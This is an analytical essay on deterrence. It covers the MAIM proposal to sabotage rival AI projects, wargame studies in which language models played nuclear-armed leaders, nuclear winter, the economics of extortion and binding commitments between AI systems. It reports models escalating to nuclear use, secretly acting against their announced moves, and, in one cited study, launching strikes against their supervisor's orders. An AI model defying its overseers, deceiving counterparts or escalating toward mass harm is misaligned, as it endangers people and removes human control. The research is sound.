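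A state has to notice a project before it can sabotage it. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) think this is feasible because the most advanced AI needs data centers that are too large and hot to hide easily underground, and because most AI companies guard their secrets poorly. Their main example of a red line is an "intelligence recursion", in which a huge fleet of AIs designs the next generation of AI without human researchers. A state that saw a rival crossing this line could start with covert sabotage, which would give the rival a chance to back down before the conflict grew. If that failed, the state could escalate to open cyberattacks, then physical strikes on data centers, and finally wider hostilities.

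| | Nuclear deterrence (MAD) | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| What a state detects | Missiles in flight, or explosions | A rival's AI research |
| Red line | A nuclear attack | Fully automated AI research |
| Response | Nuclear retaliation | Sabotage, rising by steps to open attack |
| What the target loses | Its cities | Its AI project, at least at first |
| Intended duration | Indefinite | Some years, until states agree on something more stable |

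A threat to sabotage a rival's AI project is much easier to believe than MAD's threat of retaliation, because sabotage can stop the project in time, which is what the state wants, while retaliation comes too late to save anyone. In Schelling's terms, this is closer to a warning than to a threat. But a state that gains by carrying out its threat will probably do so. Hendrycks and Khoja accept this, describing MAIM as preemption rather than retaliation and comparing it with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program.

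The long record of unexecuted nuclear threats is between states that already had nuclear weapons. States trying to keep others from getting them have been less restrained. The Soviet Union only hinted at bombing China's nuclear facilities in 1969, but the Stuxnet computer worm destroyed centrifuges at an Iranian enrichment plant, and the United States bombed Iran's enrichment sites in June 2025. If MAIM resembles these efforts to prevent proliferation, carrying out threats would be a normal part of it.

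### When the target loses only its project

A state whose AI project is successfully sabotaged loses the project and the money it spent, but it keeps its cities and its army. The first-strike formula can be applied to a state deciding whether to race for superintelligence. Let *p* be the chance that its project survives sabotage, *I* the cost of the project, and *D* any further damage the rival does if the sabotage works. Racing is worthwhile if the value of the prize is greater than (*I* + (1 − *p*)*D*) / *p*. If the rival only stops the project, *D* is zero and the threshold falls to *I*/*p*.

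| Chance that the project survives (*p*) | Threshold if the target loses only the project | Threshold if it also suffers damage of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 102 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 910 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 10,000 |

(*I* is 1 throughout.) Sabotage alone has to work 99% of the time to deter a state that values superintelligence at 100. If the state also suffered damage of 100 when its project failed, a success rate of about 50% would be enough.

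David Abecassis doubts that sabotage could be nearly that reliable. His essay *Refining MAIM* appeared in a series in which staff at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of smarter-than-human AI, give their own views. Developers who find that someone has corrupted a training run can go back to an earlier saved version. They can also cut the power before a cyberattack spreads, and they may have several kinds of hardware in many places. Even Stuxnet probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the tabletop exercises Abecassis had seen, the United States and China regularly sabotaged each other's projects, but both kept going, more slowly.

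Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND objected that a state loses about as much by halting its own project as by having a rival halt it, so it may as well race. Hendrycks and Khoja answered that MAIM can be useful even when it fails to deter. A state that expects sabotage has to spend heavily on protecting its project, which leaves less for research, and it may choose less alarming methods. This is a reasonable defense of sabotage as a policy, but it concedes a lot about deterrence, because the benefits come partly from actual attacks.

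A state could also raise *D* by threatening the target's economy or armed forces, and Abecassis thinks MAIM would probably need this. But this brings back the credibility problem because, as Wildeford and Delaney point out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, the target can make threats of its own. In 2018 the United States declared that it might respond to a severe enough cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Chinese leaders might decide that American dominance was a smaller risk than nuclear war, and leave the data centers alone. MAIM is therefore most credible at the lower steps, where the target has the least to lose.

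### Seeing the project and drawing the line

Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, list seven features that make MAD work and look for each in MAIM. They conclude that MAIM lacks four: an unmistakable trigger, a clear view of what the other side is doing, certainty about who is responsible, and a shared understanding of the rules. They are unsure about the other three: whether the means of striking back would survive, whether they would work when used, and whether the dangerous technology itself would stay under control.

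Their list makes MAD look better than it was. Officers in 1979 and 1980 could not see clearly what the other side was doing, and American intelligence tracked supposedly safe Soviet submarines. Hendrycks and Khoja make a similar point, that MAD succeeded even though its assumptions did not fully hold. They also say that MAIM does not depend on attribution, because a state will fear losing its project whether or not it can tell who attacked it. They are right about the fear, but a target that can't identify the saboteur may retaliate against the wrong country.

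The critics say that developers might hide projects by spreading their computing over many sites or building underground, and that observers may be unable to tell how dangerous even a visible project is. Abecassis adds that even developers cannot reliably predict what their next model will be able to do, and that they often improve a model considerably after its main training. A foreign government would have to judge a project's capabilities from outside.

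The defenders reply that intelligence agencies would spy on rival AI projects anyway, that these projects are currently easy to spy on, and that states could add inspections. This is convincing for locating data centers, but satellite images can't show whether the computers inside are running AI for customers or running AI that designs its own successors. A state would need informants or inspectors to find out. *Superintelligence Strategy* predicts that the threat of sabotage would get rivals to accept such inspections. Abecassis considers this circular, because a state needs inspections to know when to carry out the threat, and needs an effective threat to get the inspections.

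Red lines are harder still, because a nuclear attack is a single event, while AI research becomes automated gradually. A state could approach the line in steps too small to justify an attack, a tactic known as salami slicing. Abecassis also thinks that a recursion might run too fast for anyone to respond, and that waiting for one leaves almost no margin for error.

Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections of the time from recursion to superintelligence range from months to years. They also deny that deterrence needs an exact line. Nobody knows precisely which cyberattack would provoke an American nuclear response, yet nobody has taken down the American power grid. This example is weaker than it looks, because no company causes a blackout in a foreign country as part of its ordinary business, whereas AI companies would move toward automated research for commercial reasons even if no government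 wanted dominance. A vague line is a poor guide for someone who has a good reason to keep moving. The defenders' other suggestion, using low-level sabotage to warn the target that it has gone too far, is better, but it again means carrying out the threat in order to communicate it.

### The pressure to act early

Rehman and colleagues worried that a state might attack too soon based on poor intelligence. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a rival's project will lead to dominance, which would be a loss of 100 for the state. Sabotage now would work 80% of the time, but the risk of war adds an expected loss of 10. The average gain from acting now is 0.2 × 0.8 × 100 − 10 = 6.

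The state could instead wait a year to learn whether the project is dangerous. If sabotage would work only 30% of the time by then, the state gains 0.2 × (0.3 × 100 − 10), or 4, by waiting. It therefore attacks now, even though the project is probably harmless. If sabotage would still work 60% of the time, the state gains 10 by waiting, so it waits.

The pressure to strike comes from the chance that a rival's project will soon be out of reach, rather than from the reciprocal fear of surprise attack. Bombing a rival's data centers does not disarm it, since its hackers and missiles are elsewhere, so neither side has to strike first to keep its ability to strike. Because protecting a project could put it out of reach, Hendrycks and Khoja want states to avoid protections that rivals would find alarming, whereas nuclear strategists wanted missiles to be well protected.

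The defenders generally answer that the race for superintelligence creates the temptation to attack early, whether or not anyone adopts MAIM. Poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs would frighten states, and a country with a weak AI program, such as Russia, might prefer outright war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals. They claim only that agreed steps, constant communication and inspections would make an early attack less likely. This modest claim is probably right, but it describes a way to manage a dangerous period rather than a threat that could remain in place for generations.

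Delaney's later review of the debate, *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, quantified the argument, assuming the United States was the leader.

1. China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence (about 70%).
2. If so, China attacks American AI development and delays it by at least six months (about 60%).
3. If so, the United States backs down rather than risk a world war (about 60%).

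Multiplying these probabilities gives about 25%, which Delaney treats as the chance that MAIM slows AI by at least six months. By his own definition, though, the delay has already happened at the second step, so its probability should be about 42%. The 25% is the chance that the United States also gives way. In either case, restraint comes after China has carried out attacks. Delaney adds that a standoff would last for years or decades only if each side could verify that the other was complying.

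### Other lessons from the Cold War

Several strategists draw nearly the opposite conclusion from nuclear history. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) start from what steadied the superpower rivalry and propose making the American AI industry more resilient. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, also recommends resilience, together with mutual restraint, instead of threats of preventive war. A country that can absorb a rival's lead, or an attack on its own data centers, has less reason to panic. This approach is closer to Wohlstetter's advice about bombers and missiles than MAIM is. It works only if a country can survive a rival's lead, which Hendrycks and his coauthors doubt.

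Such disagreements are common in this literature. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw on nuclear history for lessons about AI. One of them, by Baum and colleagues, suggests that rival AI powers could coexist by threatening to retaliate against anyone who attacks their AI infrastructure. MAIM also borrows from deterrence, but it threatens the data centers that this proposal would protect.

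Critics of the analogy usually object that AI is a general-purpose technology, mostly in private hands, hard to detect and changing fast, while nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military equipment. Hatz replies that comparing the two can be useful even where they differ, because it supplies concepts and shows which policies would not transfer. For example, MAD's threats have gone unexecuted because the threatener would suffer terribly by carrying them out, and comparing MAIM with MAD shows that MAIM lacks this restraint.

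### Language models as national leaders

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne, who studies strategy at King's College London, had language models play the leaders of two fictional nuclear superpowers. He used GPT-5.2 from OpenAI, Claude Sonnet 4 from Anthropic and Gemini 3 Flash from Google. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The games used seven scenarios, including a test of an alliance, a contest over resources, a threat to a regime's survival and a crisis in which each side feared a first strike. Twelve games had a deadline.

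In each turn, both models assessed the situation and predicted the other's move. Each then announced what it would do and secretly chose what it actually did. The 30 options ranged from complete surrender, through diplomacy and conventional war, to all-out nuclear war. A nuclear move had a 5 to 15% chance of accidentally becoming more extreme, and only the side that made the move knew it was an accident.

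| Share of games in which the model went at least this far | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear signals, such as alerts | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| Use of tactical nuclear weapons | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Threat of strategic nuclear attack | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| All-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, in 95% of the games. Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) reported the 95% figure for nuclear use, while King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) reported it for nuclear threats. Both figures are in Payne's paper, since both sides also sent nuclear signals in 95% of the games. The one game without nuclear use was between two copies of GPT-5.2, which went no further than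 signals in 40 turns.

All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and in the other two cases GPT-5.2 chose a lower but still extreme option that a simulated accident raised to all-out war. Schelling's account of brinkmanship depends on this risk of unintended escalation. If each nuclear move has a 10% chance of an accident, ten moves have a 65% chance of at least one.

In 21 games, no model chose any of the eight options that involved giving something up, not even a minimal concession. The mildest option any model chose was to return to the starting position, which the models did 6.9% of the time. This is a serious problem for deterrence, because a threat can stay unexecuted only if someone is willing to stop, and sometimes to give way.

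### What the models' threats achieved

Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of the 268 nuclear-level actions, which included both signals and strikes. They de-escalated 18% of the time after actual nuclear use. Payne concludes that nuclear threats rarely deterred and more often provoked a stronger response.

The 25% mostly measures compellence. It counts moves that made a rival pull back, but not cases where fear of nuclear weapons kept a rival from attacking. The models were not unusual by that standard, since nuclear states got their way 20% of the time in Sechser and Fuhrmann's list of real threats. The first percentage counts turns and the second counts demands, but neither suggests that nuclear threats are good at making an opponent retreat. The large difference is that human leaders whose demands failed did not go on to use nuclear weapons, while the models usually did.

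One of Payne's two main conclusions about credibility is that its value to a player depends on what opponents believe the player will do. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 did roughly what it said it would, and its opponents rated it highly credible. They came to expect restraint and pushed harder, and GPT-5.2 lost every game of this kind against the other models. With a deadline, it won 75% of its games. In one of them, against Gemini, it held back for 18 turns and launched a large nuclear campaign on the next. Gemini had predicted a conventional attack because GPT-5.2's threats tended to be empty.

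The few threats that worked came from models that had already shown they would act. The human equivalent would be a state that had used nuclear weapons, so gaining credibility this way is not reassuring.

Payne also concludes that credibility on both sides can speed up a war. When Claude played itself, each copy believed the other's threats, yet they reached the nuclear options on turn 4 and finished the game by turn 7. But two copies of GPT-5.2 also believed each other, and their game was peaceful and lasted 40 turns. Two copies of Gemini distrusted each other and went nuclear on turn 1. Three games, each with a different model and scenario, cannot separate the effect of credibility from the effect of the model or the crisis.

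### A war in which nobody dies

The models risked only losing a game in these simulated wars, and the rules rewarded escalation. In each turn, the side that chose the more extreme action generally gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions. A five-point lead ended the game at once, so the loser had no chance to retaliate. The game ended in mutual destruction only if both sides chose all-out war in the same turn. The rules therefore often excluded a second strike, even though Payne's superpowers had thousands of warheads between them.

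The instructions also encouraged boldness. One leader's profile described him as risk-tolerant and eager for prestige, and some scenarios included a statement that the model's opportunity might not come again. A human player with the same rules might well have used nuclear weapons too. Lamparth and colleagues had earlier found language models more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated US-China crisis, which is some evidence that people would have been more careful, but that simulation had no nuclear options.

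Payne suggests that the models may lack the fear that restrained Kennedy and Khrushchev, or that humans may have kept the taboo only because no crisis has been severe enough to break it. The experiment cannot establish which explanation is correct. It does show that training on a great deal of writing about deterrence is not enough to produce restraint, since the models generated fluent discussion of credibility and escalation while they fought.

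### Do later tests agree?

Two studies from August 2026 used mostly newer models and got very different results. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), eight models advised real countries in 76 crisis scenarios written by experts. They chose among doing nothing, threatening or using conventional force, and threatening or using nuclear force. Every model recommended nuclear use in fewer than 2% of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. The models recommended nuclear threats much more often, in 8 to 22% of answers depending on the model.

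In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) gave nine models the last move of a game against an enemy with no nuclear weapons, where a launch was certain to win and could not bring retaliation. In one version, the model was already winning and did not need to launch, but GPT-5.2, Mistral Large 3, Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek V3.2 launched every time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched 40% of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 never did, although Opus launched in 90% of runs when it would otherwise have lost.

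Both of these studies and Payne's included GPT-5.2, which makes it possible to compare the settings.

| Setting | How often GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons |
|---|---|
| Payne, no deadline | 17% of games |
| Payne, with a deadline | 100% of games |
| Jensen and colleagues, advice to a real country | Under 2% of answers |
| Touchent, last move, no retaliation possible (in English) | 100% of runs |

The same model was most willing to use nuclear weapons when it had a game to win and little time left, and least willing when it was giving advice about a real country. Payne's result therefore held for later models in a game that rewarded a launch, but not in a policy exercise without a score. Neither of the newer studies had an opponent who could respond, so they could not test his finding that threats seldom made opponents back down.

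Part of the gap also arises because the rate is measured per answer in one study and per game in the other. A risk that looks negligible in a single answer can become alarming over a long crisis. A typical game in Payne's study had about 16 turns, or 32 decisions by the two sides. If each decision had an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, the chance of at least one use in the game would be about 48%.

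Small changes in wording also had large effects. Touchent found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 stopped launching needlessly when the prompt was in Japanese. On the English prompt, its launch rate rose from 40% to 93% when it was also told to write out its reasoning in English, and was 37% when it was told to reason in Japanese. In Japanese, the model often mentioned the deaths of millions, which the prompt had not. Some models seem to have something like the nuclear taboo, but it depends on cues unrelated to the strategic situation.

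The older research also raises a worry about control. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes simulations by Xu and colleagues in which models launched nuclear strikes against their supervisor's orders. These models failed on the "never" side of the always/never dilemma. Jensen and colleagues count seven of the nine nuclear states as having said that humans will stay in control of nuclear use, while Bunn counts all nine. The two that Jensen and colleagues leave out are Israel and North Korea. The models chose nuclear threats or nuclear use most often when advising North Korea, in 31% of answers, compared with 10% when advising the United States.

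The models' answers also varied from run to run. Jensen and colleagues put every question to each model five times, and all five answers matched for only 43% of the crisis questions. For 24% of them, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An enemy could not be sure what a government that followed such advice would do, and this might deter him, as any threat that leaves something to chance might. But a leader who practices brinkmanship tries to choose how much risk to take, whereas here the risk would depend on which of the model's answers the government happened to read.

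## Threats that cost the threatener little to carry out

In Payne's game, a language model that launched nuclear weapons could lose only points. A government that carried out a nuclear threat could expect to lose cities, and its own bombs might ruin its harvests even if nobody fired back. A party that threatens something only its target cares about may face neither loss.

### What a nuclear attack does to the attacker

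Between nuclear rivals, an attacker's largest likely loss is from retaliation, which happens only if the enemy still has working weapons and somebody chooses to fire them. The attack itself would cause other losses. Smoke from burning cities could block sunlight and shorten growing seasons, and fallout would drift across borders. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a review ordered by the US Congress, warns that supply chains, financial systems and communication networks could spread a local shock around the world.

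The attacker would also lose allies and face sanctions, which *N* represented as the penalty for breaking the norm against nuclear use. Costlow (2024), in *Tailoring Deterrence by Studying Restraints at the Nuclear Brink*, adds that outsiders may join the war on the victim's side and that others may see the attack as a sign of weakness.

Let *S* be all the harm, including *N*, that the attack does to the attacker even if the enemy cannot reply. By the first-strike formula, a strike is then worthwhile only if the value of winning exceeds

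(*I* + *S* + (1 − *p*)*D*) / *p*.

The threshold was about 11 with a 99% chance of disarming the enemy, *I* at 1 and *D* at 1,000. It rises to about 112 if *S* is 100. Finding the enemy's last submarine would not reduce *S*, but smaller, more accurate warheads might reduce it by starting fewer fires.

In the 1980s, the astronomer Carl Sagan argued that even if the United States won a nuclear war with little damage from retaliation, the smoke from burning Soviet-bloc cities could threaten the country's survival (Ross, 2025, *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*). Scientists who share this view call it "self-assured destruction".

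### How bad would nuclear winter be?

Robock, Xia and Mian (2026), in *Willful ignorance of the global impact of nuclear war*, set out the case for severe effects. If a war between India and Pakistan put 5 million metric tons of black smoke into the stratosphere, world production of maize, wheat, rice and soybeans would fall by about 12% in the first year. A war between the United States and Russia could produce 150 million tons, and about six billion people would starve. The estimate of deaths assumes that international trade stops, and that each country fully feeds as many people as it can and gives the rest nothing. But it also assumes that people waste no food and eat some of the crops now fed to livestock, which lowers the estimate.

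The National Academies' committee was much more cautious. It proposed four scenarios for future research, with 1, 150, 400 and 2,000 warheads, whereas many older studies had assumed tens of thousands. It ran no simulations and did not predict an outcome for any scenario. It judged that researchers understand the climate fairly well but know much less about how cities would burn and how societies would react. Errors also build up from one step to the next. The committee excluded fallout because Congress had not asked about it.

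According to Ross, the existing studies largely agree that a great deal of soot high in the atmosphere would cool the planet, but disagree about whether fires would lift that much soot so high. Scientists at universities and civilian agencies tend to expect severe cooling, while scientists at Livermore and Los Alamos, which design American nuclear weapons, tend to doubt it. Ross attributes much of this split to the institutions' interests. Those interests may explain who raises which doubts, but they are not evidence of how high the smoke would rise. A United Nations panel will report in 2027. Pugwash's *The Effects of a Nuclear War* (2026) described the panel's work as still under way in November.

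Deterrence depends on how much of the harm would reach the attacker. The University of Exeter's *Nuclear War at Ukraine-Russia border could trigger years of global climate disruption* describes a simulation of a small war in which Russia cooled by about 5°C in the first year and the United States by about 4°C. The effects lasted about six years, and some 40% of the long-lived radioactive material fell on the Southern Hemisphere. Damage to the ozone layer would add to the harm. *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (2026) estimates that even a war between India and Pakistan would cause thousands of additional skin cancer deaths in the United States, China and Russia.

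In *A national pragmatic safety limit for nuclear weapon quantities*, Pearce and Denkenberger (2018) asked whether an aggressor could feed itself without trade after a nuclear attack. They made optimistic assumptions about every unknown, chose a rich country with plenty of farmland, and assumed that nobody retaliated. Even so, they concluded that using more than 100 warheads would do unacceptable damage to the aggressor's own society. The figure of 100 is tentative, because it depends on smoke from the fires reaching the stratosphere, which is among the least certain steps in the analysis.

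*S* also restrains leaders only if they believe in it. Scientists did not describe nuclear winter until the early 1980s, so it cannot explain why leaders held back in the first decades of the nuclear age, though a vaguer fear might. In 1958 President Eisenhower's adviser Robert Cutler wrote to him that nobody knew how a nuclear war would affect the weather or crops, and that it might extinguish life on the planet. Robock and colleagues point out that the Pentagon's models still cover little beyond blast and some fallout.

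Some nuclear strategists prefer not to dwell on the damage that retaliation would do to the defender's own climate, because an enemy might conclude that the United States would never use its weapons. They have a point, since harm to the threatener makes a threat both less likely to be carried out and harder to believe. In the simple game of attack and retaliation, the defender lost 10 more by retaliating. If climate damage added another 100 to that loss, the survivors would need a much stronger wish for revenge to retaliate.

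A Heritage Foundation (2025) paper quotes a Cold War theorist who thought a threat of limited nuclear use had some credibility because carrying it out was not national suicide. A single warhead would also probably start too few fires to affect the climate. If the target has no nuclear weapons, the main remaining restraint is the norm against nuclear use. Limited threats against such countries are the closest nuclear precedent for threats that the threatener could carry out with little harm to itself.

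### A harm that only one side dreads

In MacAskill and Moorhouse's example, Alice can mistreat any number of animals without minding. She has to pay for the cages, but any other harm to her would come from someone's decision to punish her, and that person may have good reasons not to. In a nuclear war, by contrast, soot over the attacker's fields does damage whether or not anyone decides to retaliate.

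Larger nuclear threats are also more dangerous for the threatener to carry out, because more burning cities would produce more smoke, which would harm everyone. Alice would lose only the money she paid for more cages. If she could cause the same suffering at half the price, Bob would dread it just as much, and she would have less reason to hold back.

Tobias Baumann, who studies how to prevent vast future suffering, gives a simple example of extortion in *Factors of extortion scenarios*. Alice and Bob each own $10,000. Alice can press a button that destroys all of Bob's money but costs her $500, and she threatens to do so unless he sends her $1,000. Baumann thinks extortion works well only if three conditions are sufficiently met, as they are here.

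- Alice can gain much more than she can lose. She stands to gain $1,000 and to lose $500, a ratio of 2.
- Bob can gain little by refusing compared with what he risks. He saves $1,000 if she is bluffing and loses a further $9,000 if she isn't.
- The threat hurts Bob much more than Alice. He loses 20 times as much as she does.

In the earlier nuclear examples, the prize was 10 and the disaster was 1,000, so the first ratio was 0.01. The third ratio was about 1 because both sides faced ruin.

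Alice's threat isn't credible just because it would cost her little to carry out, since she gains nothing by pressing the button after Bob refuses. *Threats Without Binding Commitment* (Shavell and Spier, 2002) shows that a one-off threat cannot extract money if carrying it out costs the threatener anything, unless she has bound herself to do it. In the paper's model, Bob would be as safe if carrying out the threat cost Alice $5 as if it cost her $500.

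If Alice would instead gain by pressing the button, she would want to press it even after Bob had paid. If the game has a known last round, Bob pays nothing and she presses it. If it has no fixed end, he can keep her from pressing it by paying her indefinitely, because she would lose the later payments if she pressed it.

An Alice who takes no pleasure in Bob's losses therefore needs either a commitment she can't escape or other victims who are watching.

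### When carrying out a threat pays

Baumann observes that carrying out a threat makes later ones more credible, but he does not estimate by how much. The calculation that follows extends his example and is only an illustration.

Suppose Bob has refused, and Alice has *n* more targets, each with $1,000 to hand over. Pressing the button costs her *c* and raises each target's chance of paying by Δ. She comes out ahead if

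*c* < Δ × $1,000 × *n*.

With ten targets left, a button that costs Alice $500 to press is worth pressing if it makes each target more than 5 percentage points more likely to pay. If pressing it cost her whole $10,000, each target's chance of paying would have to rise from zero to 100% for her just to break even.

The inequality leaves out what she will spend carrying out threats against later targets who refuse. If she always carries out her threats and a share *q* of her targets pay, she makes an average of $1,000 × *q* − *c*(1 − *q*) per target, which is positive only if *q* is above *c*/($1,000 + *c*).

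| Cost of carrying out the threat | Rise needed with 10 targets left | Rise needed with 100 left | Share of targets that must pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | 0.5 points | 0.05 points | 5% |
| $500 | 5 points | 0.5 points | 33% |
| $2,500 | 25 points | 2.5 points | 71% |
| $10,000 | 100 points | 10 points | 91% |

The last column is worrying because it shows that Alice can profit even if she carries out nearly two-thirds of her threats at $500 each, or almost 95% of them at $50 each. An extortionist who lost $10,000 each time would have to stop if more than about 9% of her targets refused. When carrying out a threat costs little, an extortionist can therefore carry out many and still profit. We can infer little about how many from the nuclear record, because carrying out a nuclear threat would have been ruinous for the threatener.

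*Credible threats in extortion* (Konrad and Skaperdas, 1997), an economics paper on organized crime, reaches a similar result about the number of victims. In its model, a gang decides in advance how much to invest in the means of violence, and its victims are unsure how much it has invested. The gang extorts no one when there are few potential victims, but when there are many, every stable outcome includes both extortion and some actual violence. Dal Bó describes a corrupt judge who gives unduly harsh sentences to defendants who don't bribe her, so that later defendants will. Because the defendants serve the sentences, she loses about as little by carrying out her threat as Alice does.

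In this respect, crime is a closer and less comforting precedent for Alice than nuclear deterrence is. *Extortion* (Konrad and Skaperdas, 1998) reports that gangs extort businesses in virtually all economies, and shows that destroying property can be part of a stable arrangement. It also finds that gangs may respond to more police protection by increasing their activity.

Alice's reputation could also work against her. Baumann expects, though he is far from sure, that extortion usually sends a signal that hurts the extortionist, because others become less willing to cooperate with her. If the remaining targets respond by refusing on principle, Δ is zero or negative and even a $50 button is a waste of money. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo found that past conduct affects later challenges between states, but their data do not cover serial extortion.

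Several extortionists might also threaten the same person. If ten of them each demanded $1,000 from Bob, paying them all would take everything he owns. He could lose no more than that by refusing, so he might as well refuse. Baumann tentatively expects such "threat auctions" to work badly for this reason. They could still end in disaster for Bob, since he can't satisfy everyone.

### Giving Alice something to lose

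Baumann then gives Bob a button too. Bob's button destroys $2,000 of Alice's money and $1,000 of his own, and he can go into debt. If Bob is certain to press it after Alice presses hers, carrying out her threat costs her $2,500 and Bob $11,000 across both buttons. Her ratio of possible gain to possible loss falls from 2 to 0.4, and the harm to Bob is only 4.4 times the harm to her.

Suppose carrying out the threat would make each of ten later targets 20 percentage points more likely to pay, which is worth $2,000 to her. Bob's button then deters her only if she thinks there is more than a 75% chance that he would press it. An unlikely punishment deters only if it is very large. In the earlier game, a 1% chance of nuclear retaliation was enough because the damage was about a hundred times the prize, but Bob's button does far less damage relative to what she stands to gain.

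Mutual deterrence can return only if each party values something that the other could still harm after being harmed itself. First consider a case where both parties value something the other can harm. Suppose Alice loves ancient forests, Bob doesn't care about them, and losing them would be as bad for her as losing $10,000. If Bob might burn them in retaliation, she is deterred once she sees more than a 15% chance of it. Mistreating animals does not disarm Bob, so he can still retaliate unless Alice also attacks his means of doing so. He would also lose little by burning the forests, which makes his retaliation easier to believe, just as Alice's threat was dangerous because she would lose little by carrying it out.

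This is a real standoff, and the nuclear precedent is relevant to it. It carries the same dangers, including false alarms and accidents, and Bob could start demanding money for the safety of the forests. It also carries a new danger, because a nuclear exchange soon exhausts both sides, while Alice and Bob could keep burning and mistreating for as long as either had the means.

Now suppose that Alice has no forests and wants only to own as much as possible. Bob can't create anything she considers worse than nothing, so he can only threaten her property.

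### Can anyone with goals be deterred?

Almost nobody is beyond deterrence in principle, because anyone who wants something needs resources to get it and so has something to lose. The Forethought essay supports the premise about needing resources, since MacAskill and Moorhouse expect that almost any plan for the future will involve acquiring knowledge, building complex things and feats of engineering. An agent that wants to do any of this can't be indifferent to losing the means. But this doesn't establish how strongly the prospect of that loss would deter it.

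Losing resources matters less to some agents than to others. If Alice has $10,000 but needs only $100 for her goal, Bob could destroy 99% of her wealth without hindering her. If every dollar counts equally toward her goal, losing a tenth of her wealth sets her back by a tenth. Threats to resources therefore work better on ambitious agents than on easily satisfied ones.

Alice also can't lose more than she has, but she may gain far more. Ten victims who each own $10,000, and would give up all of it to prevent something terrible, could pay her $100,000 in total. By Powell's formula, a party that stands to win $100,000 and lose $10,000 would accept a risk of up to 91%, compared with about 1% in the nuclear example. The worse the harm she can threaten, the more her victims will pay, while her own maximum loss stays the same.

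Some threateners have very little to lose. Baumann discusses terrorists who hold an American journalist hostage and demand $1 million. They lose almost nothing by killing the journalist, although the United States can threaten to hunt them down. A rich extortionist might put herself in a similar position by delegating the threat to an agent that owns nothing and wants only to carry it out. Retaliation would then deter her only if her target could trace the threat back to her.

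Baumann suggests ensuring that all future agents are vulnerable or risk-averse enough that they dare not threaten others. But vulnerability also invites extortion. Someone who loves forests is easier to deter than someone who loves nothing, but also easier to extort. A party that understood this might prefer to have as few attachments as possible that others could threaten, which would make it harder to deter.

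### A victim who will not retaliate

In the third and hardest pair, Alice loves her forests, but Bob believes it would be wrong to burn them and would never do it. If Alice knows this, Bob can't deter her by threatening to burn them. He is in the same position as Kavka's good nation, which can't intend to retaliate without corrupting itself.

Bob may still be able to deter Alice if she doubts that he would keep to his principles after seeing what she had done. In this example, a 15% doubt is enough. He might also object to burning forests but not to wrecking her cages or seizing her money. *Is Nuclear Deterrence Ethical and Legal?* describes a similar compromise for nuclear weapons, which is to aim only at military targets and use no more weapons than it takes to destroy them. Cold War deterrence relied instead on the prospect of general disaster. Bob's restrained threat would punish Alice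 less, so the punishment has to be more certain to deter her.

Others could also retaliate on Bob's behalf. Nuclear war gives bystanders a strong reason to care, because countries that took no part in it might starve, and Robock and colleagues note that 100 countries have joined the treaty banning nuclear weapons. The mistreatment of animals, by contrast, matters only to people who care about animals. In Baumann's terms, the overlap between Bob's values and those of powerful parties protects him. Alice has to reckon with every powerful party that shares his concern, so he is an ideal target if none of them do.

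The target of a threat would be safer if people objected to all extortion, regardless of what was threatened. Most parties have a reason to object, since extortion destroys more than it transfers and any of them might be the next victim. But each would prefer that others punish the extortionist, and a party confident of always being the threatener has no reason to join. MacAskill and Moorhouse likewise doubt that a legal system that reliably prevented such threats would be both acceptable to everyone and stable.

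Being numerous helps victims only if they act together. Suppose ten people with Bob's values each own $1,000. If they all retaliate whenever Alice harms one of them, she can take only a tenth as much from each as before, but she faces the same retaliation. If they don't, she can target them one at a time, as Baumann suggests ransomware gangs may do.

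## Binding commitments between advanced AI systems

An extortionist who gains nothing by carrying out a threat needs some way to bind herself to it. Governments have few ways to do this, because a president can always change his mind and his enemies can't verify what he has decided. An AI system might be able to rewrite its own code so that it will keep its word, and then let the other side inspect the code. That would make both its threats and its promises far more believable.

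### Why rational parties fight

War destroys resources that the two sides could have divided, so both should prefer some deal to fighting. In 1995 the political scientist James Fearon asked why rational states fight anyway. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* sets out the bargaining model that grew from Fearon's work. Two sides dispute resources worth 1 in total. If they fight, the war destroys a share *d* of the resources, and A wins the rest with probability *p*. Fighting is worth *p*(1 − *d*) to A and (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*) to B. With even chances and a fifth of the resources destroyed, each side expects 0.4 from a war, so both prefer any deal that gives A between 0.4 and 0.6.

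The range of acceptable deals is as wide as the share that war destroys. If an evenly matched war would destroy 90% of what is at stake, both sides prefer to war any division that gives one side between 5% and 95%. Nuclear rivals therefore have very strong reasons to settle, but the model doesn't determine who gets the larger share.

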